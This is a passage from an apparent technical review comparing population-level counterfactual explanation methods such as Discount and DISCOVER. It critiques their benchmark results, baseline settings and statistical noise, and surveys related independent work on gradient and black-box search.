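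Results don't carry over from one paper to the other either. On HELOC, Discount's average input distance for a neural network and a support vector machine was 0.272 in the tests by You and colleagues and 0.120 in those by Gu and colleagues. DiCE's fell much further, from 0.419 to 0.022. A change of units would have lowered both by the same factor, so something else must have changed, such as the DiCE settings or version. DiCE can't have been following the model's gradient on the tree models included in the later tests.

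A fairer test would run both solvers on the same factual rows with a range of limits, then compare their output distances at equal input distances, such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. You et al. varied the limit on the input distance in their blood pressure example, but only for Discount.

Each DISCOVER run starts from only 50 rows. If the squared gap between output and target varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 50 rows has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the difference between the solvers' output distances on COMPAS. Starting both solvers from the same rows would remove some of this noise, and repeating the comparison on 20 different samples would show how much remains.

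The results tables don't show how often each solver fails the final statistical check and returns nothing, which could bias the averages. For example, if Discount returns an answer for ten samples and DISCOVER returns one only for the seven easiest, DISCOVER could have better averages despite being less useful.

The baselines were at a disadvantage because their designers had other goals. DiCE tries to change each row's label, which only requires a score just above 0.5. If the target is 1, that score leaves a squared gap of almost 0.25. DiCE's output distances on COMPAS were 0.227 and 0.238, about what one would expect if it stopped soon after each label changed. This assumes that Gu and colleagues used a target of 1, as You et al. did; they say only that they constructed the targets using a decision threshold of 0.5. Gu and colleagues ran the baselines with default or recommended settings,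 but they could easily have given DiCE a better chance by asking it for a score of 0.9 instead of a new label.

The tree experiments also don't test Discount on a smoothed or copied version of the trees, which is the most important baseline for choosing between gradients and black-box search. DISCOVER's lead over DiCE doesn't show that it would beat this baseline. No experiment compares choosing rows by score with choosing the same number at random, so it is unclear how much the row scores contribute.

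### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have replicated the results for Discount or DISCOVER. The closest thing to a further test of Discount comes from *Joint Distribution–Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2026), which shares two authors with the Discount paper. It presents the method behind the COLA library, which removes unnecessary edits from a finished counterfactual. The method matches edited rows to factual rows by optimal transport, scores each changed value by its contribution to the output, and keeps the changes that contribute most.

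They applied it to counterfactuals from Discount, DiCE, AReS, GLOBE and a nearest-neighbour method. On average, 26% to 45% of the original feature changes were enough to achieve the full effect on the outputs. On HELOC, about 8 changes had the same effect as the original 17. Each average covers only four randomly chosen combinations of counterfactual method and model, so the results don't rank Discount against the others. They do suggest that an analyst should try removing changes before deciding that one method's explanation is larger than another's, since part of the difference may be easy to eliminate.

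The broadest independent benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), includes neither solver. It compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and data splits for every method. No method was best on every measure. AReS again changed few labels, succeeding for only 17% of rows on the Adult census data, while GLOBE succeeded for nearly all. You et al. found much the same, so the poor coverage of AReS in their tests probably wasn't because they ran it badly.

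Furman and colleagues also directly compared a gradient search with a black-box search on models that predict a number. The gradient search was Wachter and colleagues' method. The black-box search, CEARM, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the queries made so far and uses it to choose the next one. Both had to raise each prediction by 20% of the target variable's range.

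Neither method was very accurate. Both had to raise the prediction by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both missed the target by about 0.1 on average, or half the requested change. The gradient search took 7.4 seconds, compared with 69.5 for CEARM, and produced more realistic rows.

This result applies to populations better than most results do, because Discount and DISCOVER also have a numerical target for each row once the transport plan has matched rows to targets. It supports using gradients on smooth models when they are available. It doesn't cover the rest of the population problem, in which rows change order and exchange targets, and the input distance depends on the whole table. The speed advantage may also differ for DISCOVER, which proposes edits at random and doesn't have to fit a statistical model between queries.

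Furman and colleagues tested only linear models and neural networks, so their benchmark provides no evidence about trees. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) includes XGBoost ensembles with 50 trees per class, but each method only has to find one point with a different label, which it can do without coming close to a numerical target.

Work on reducing the number of queries is more relevant to black-box search. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, also use Bayesian optimisation, for a model that returns only a yes or no. Their method estimates the probability of a yes at every point and the uncertainty of that estimate, then queries the point with the highest expected improvement. They report that it needs fewer queries than existing methods on datasets with 21 to 784 features.

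DISCOVER could use this idea, since it makes no use of the candidates it rejects. The benefit might be even greater for a population, because a query made for one customer also provides information about similar customers. But Guerrero and Rojas assume that the model's output varies smoothly, whereas a tree ensemble's output changes in steps. In the standard form of their statistical model, the computation also grows with the cube of the number of queries, so a search with 50,000 queries would need an approximation.

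Among work by researchers with no connection to Discount or DISCOVER, the transport maps of Valero-Leal and colleagues come closest to addressing the population problem. On linear classifiers, their maps moved the group only negligibly further than methods that choose each edit freely. On other models, they report that the maps significantly outperformed the baselines. These results are encouraging for coordinating edits across a population, but the maps only had to get each person past a threshold, which is easier than matching a chosen output distribution.
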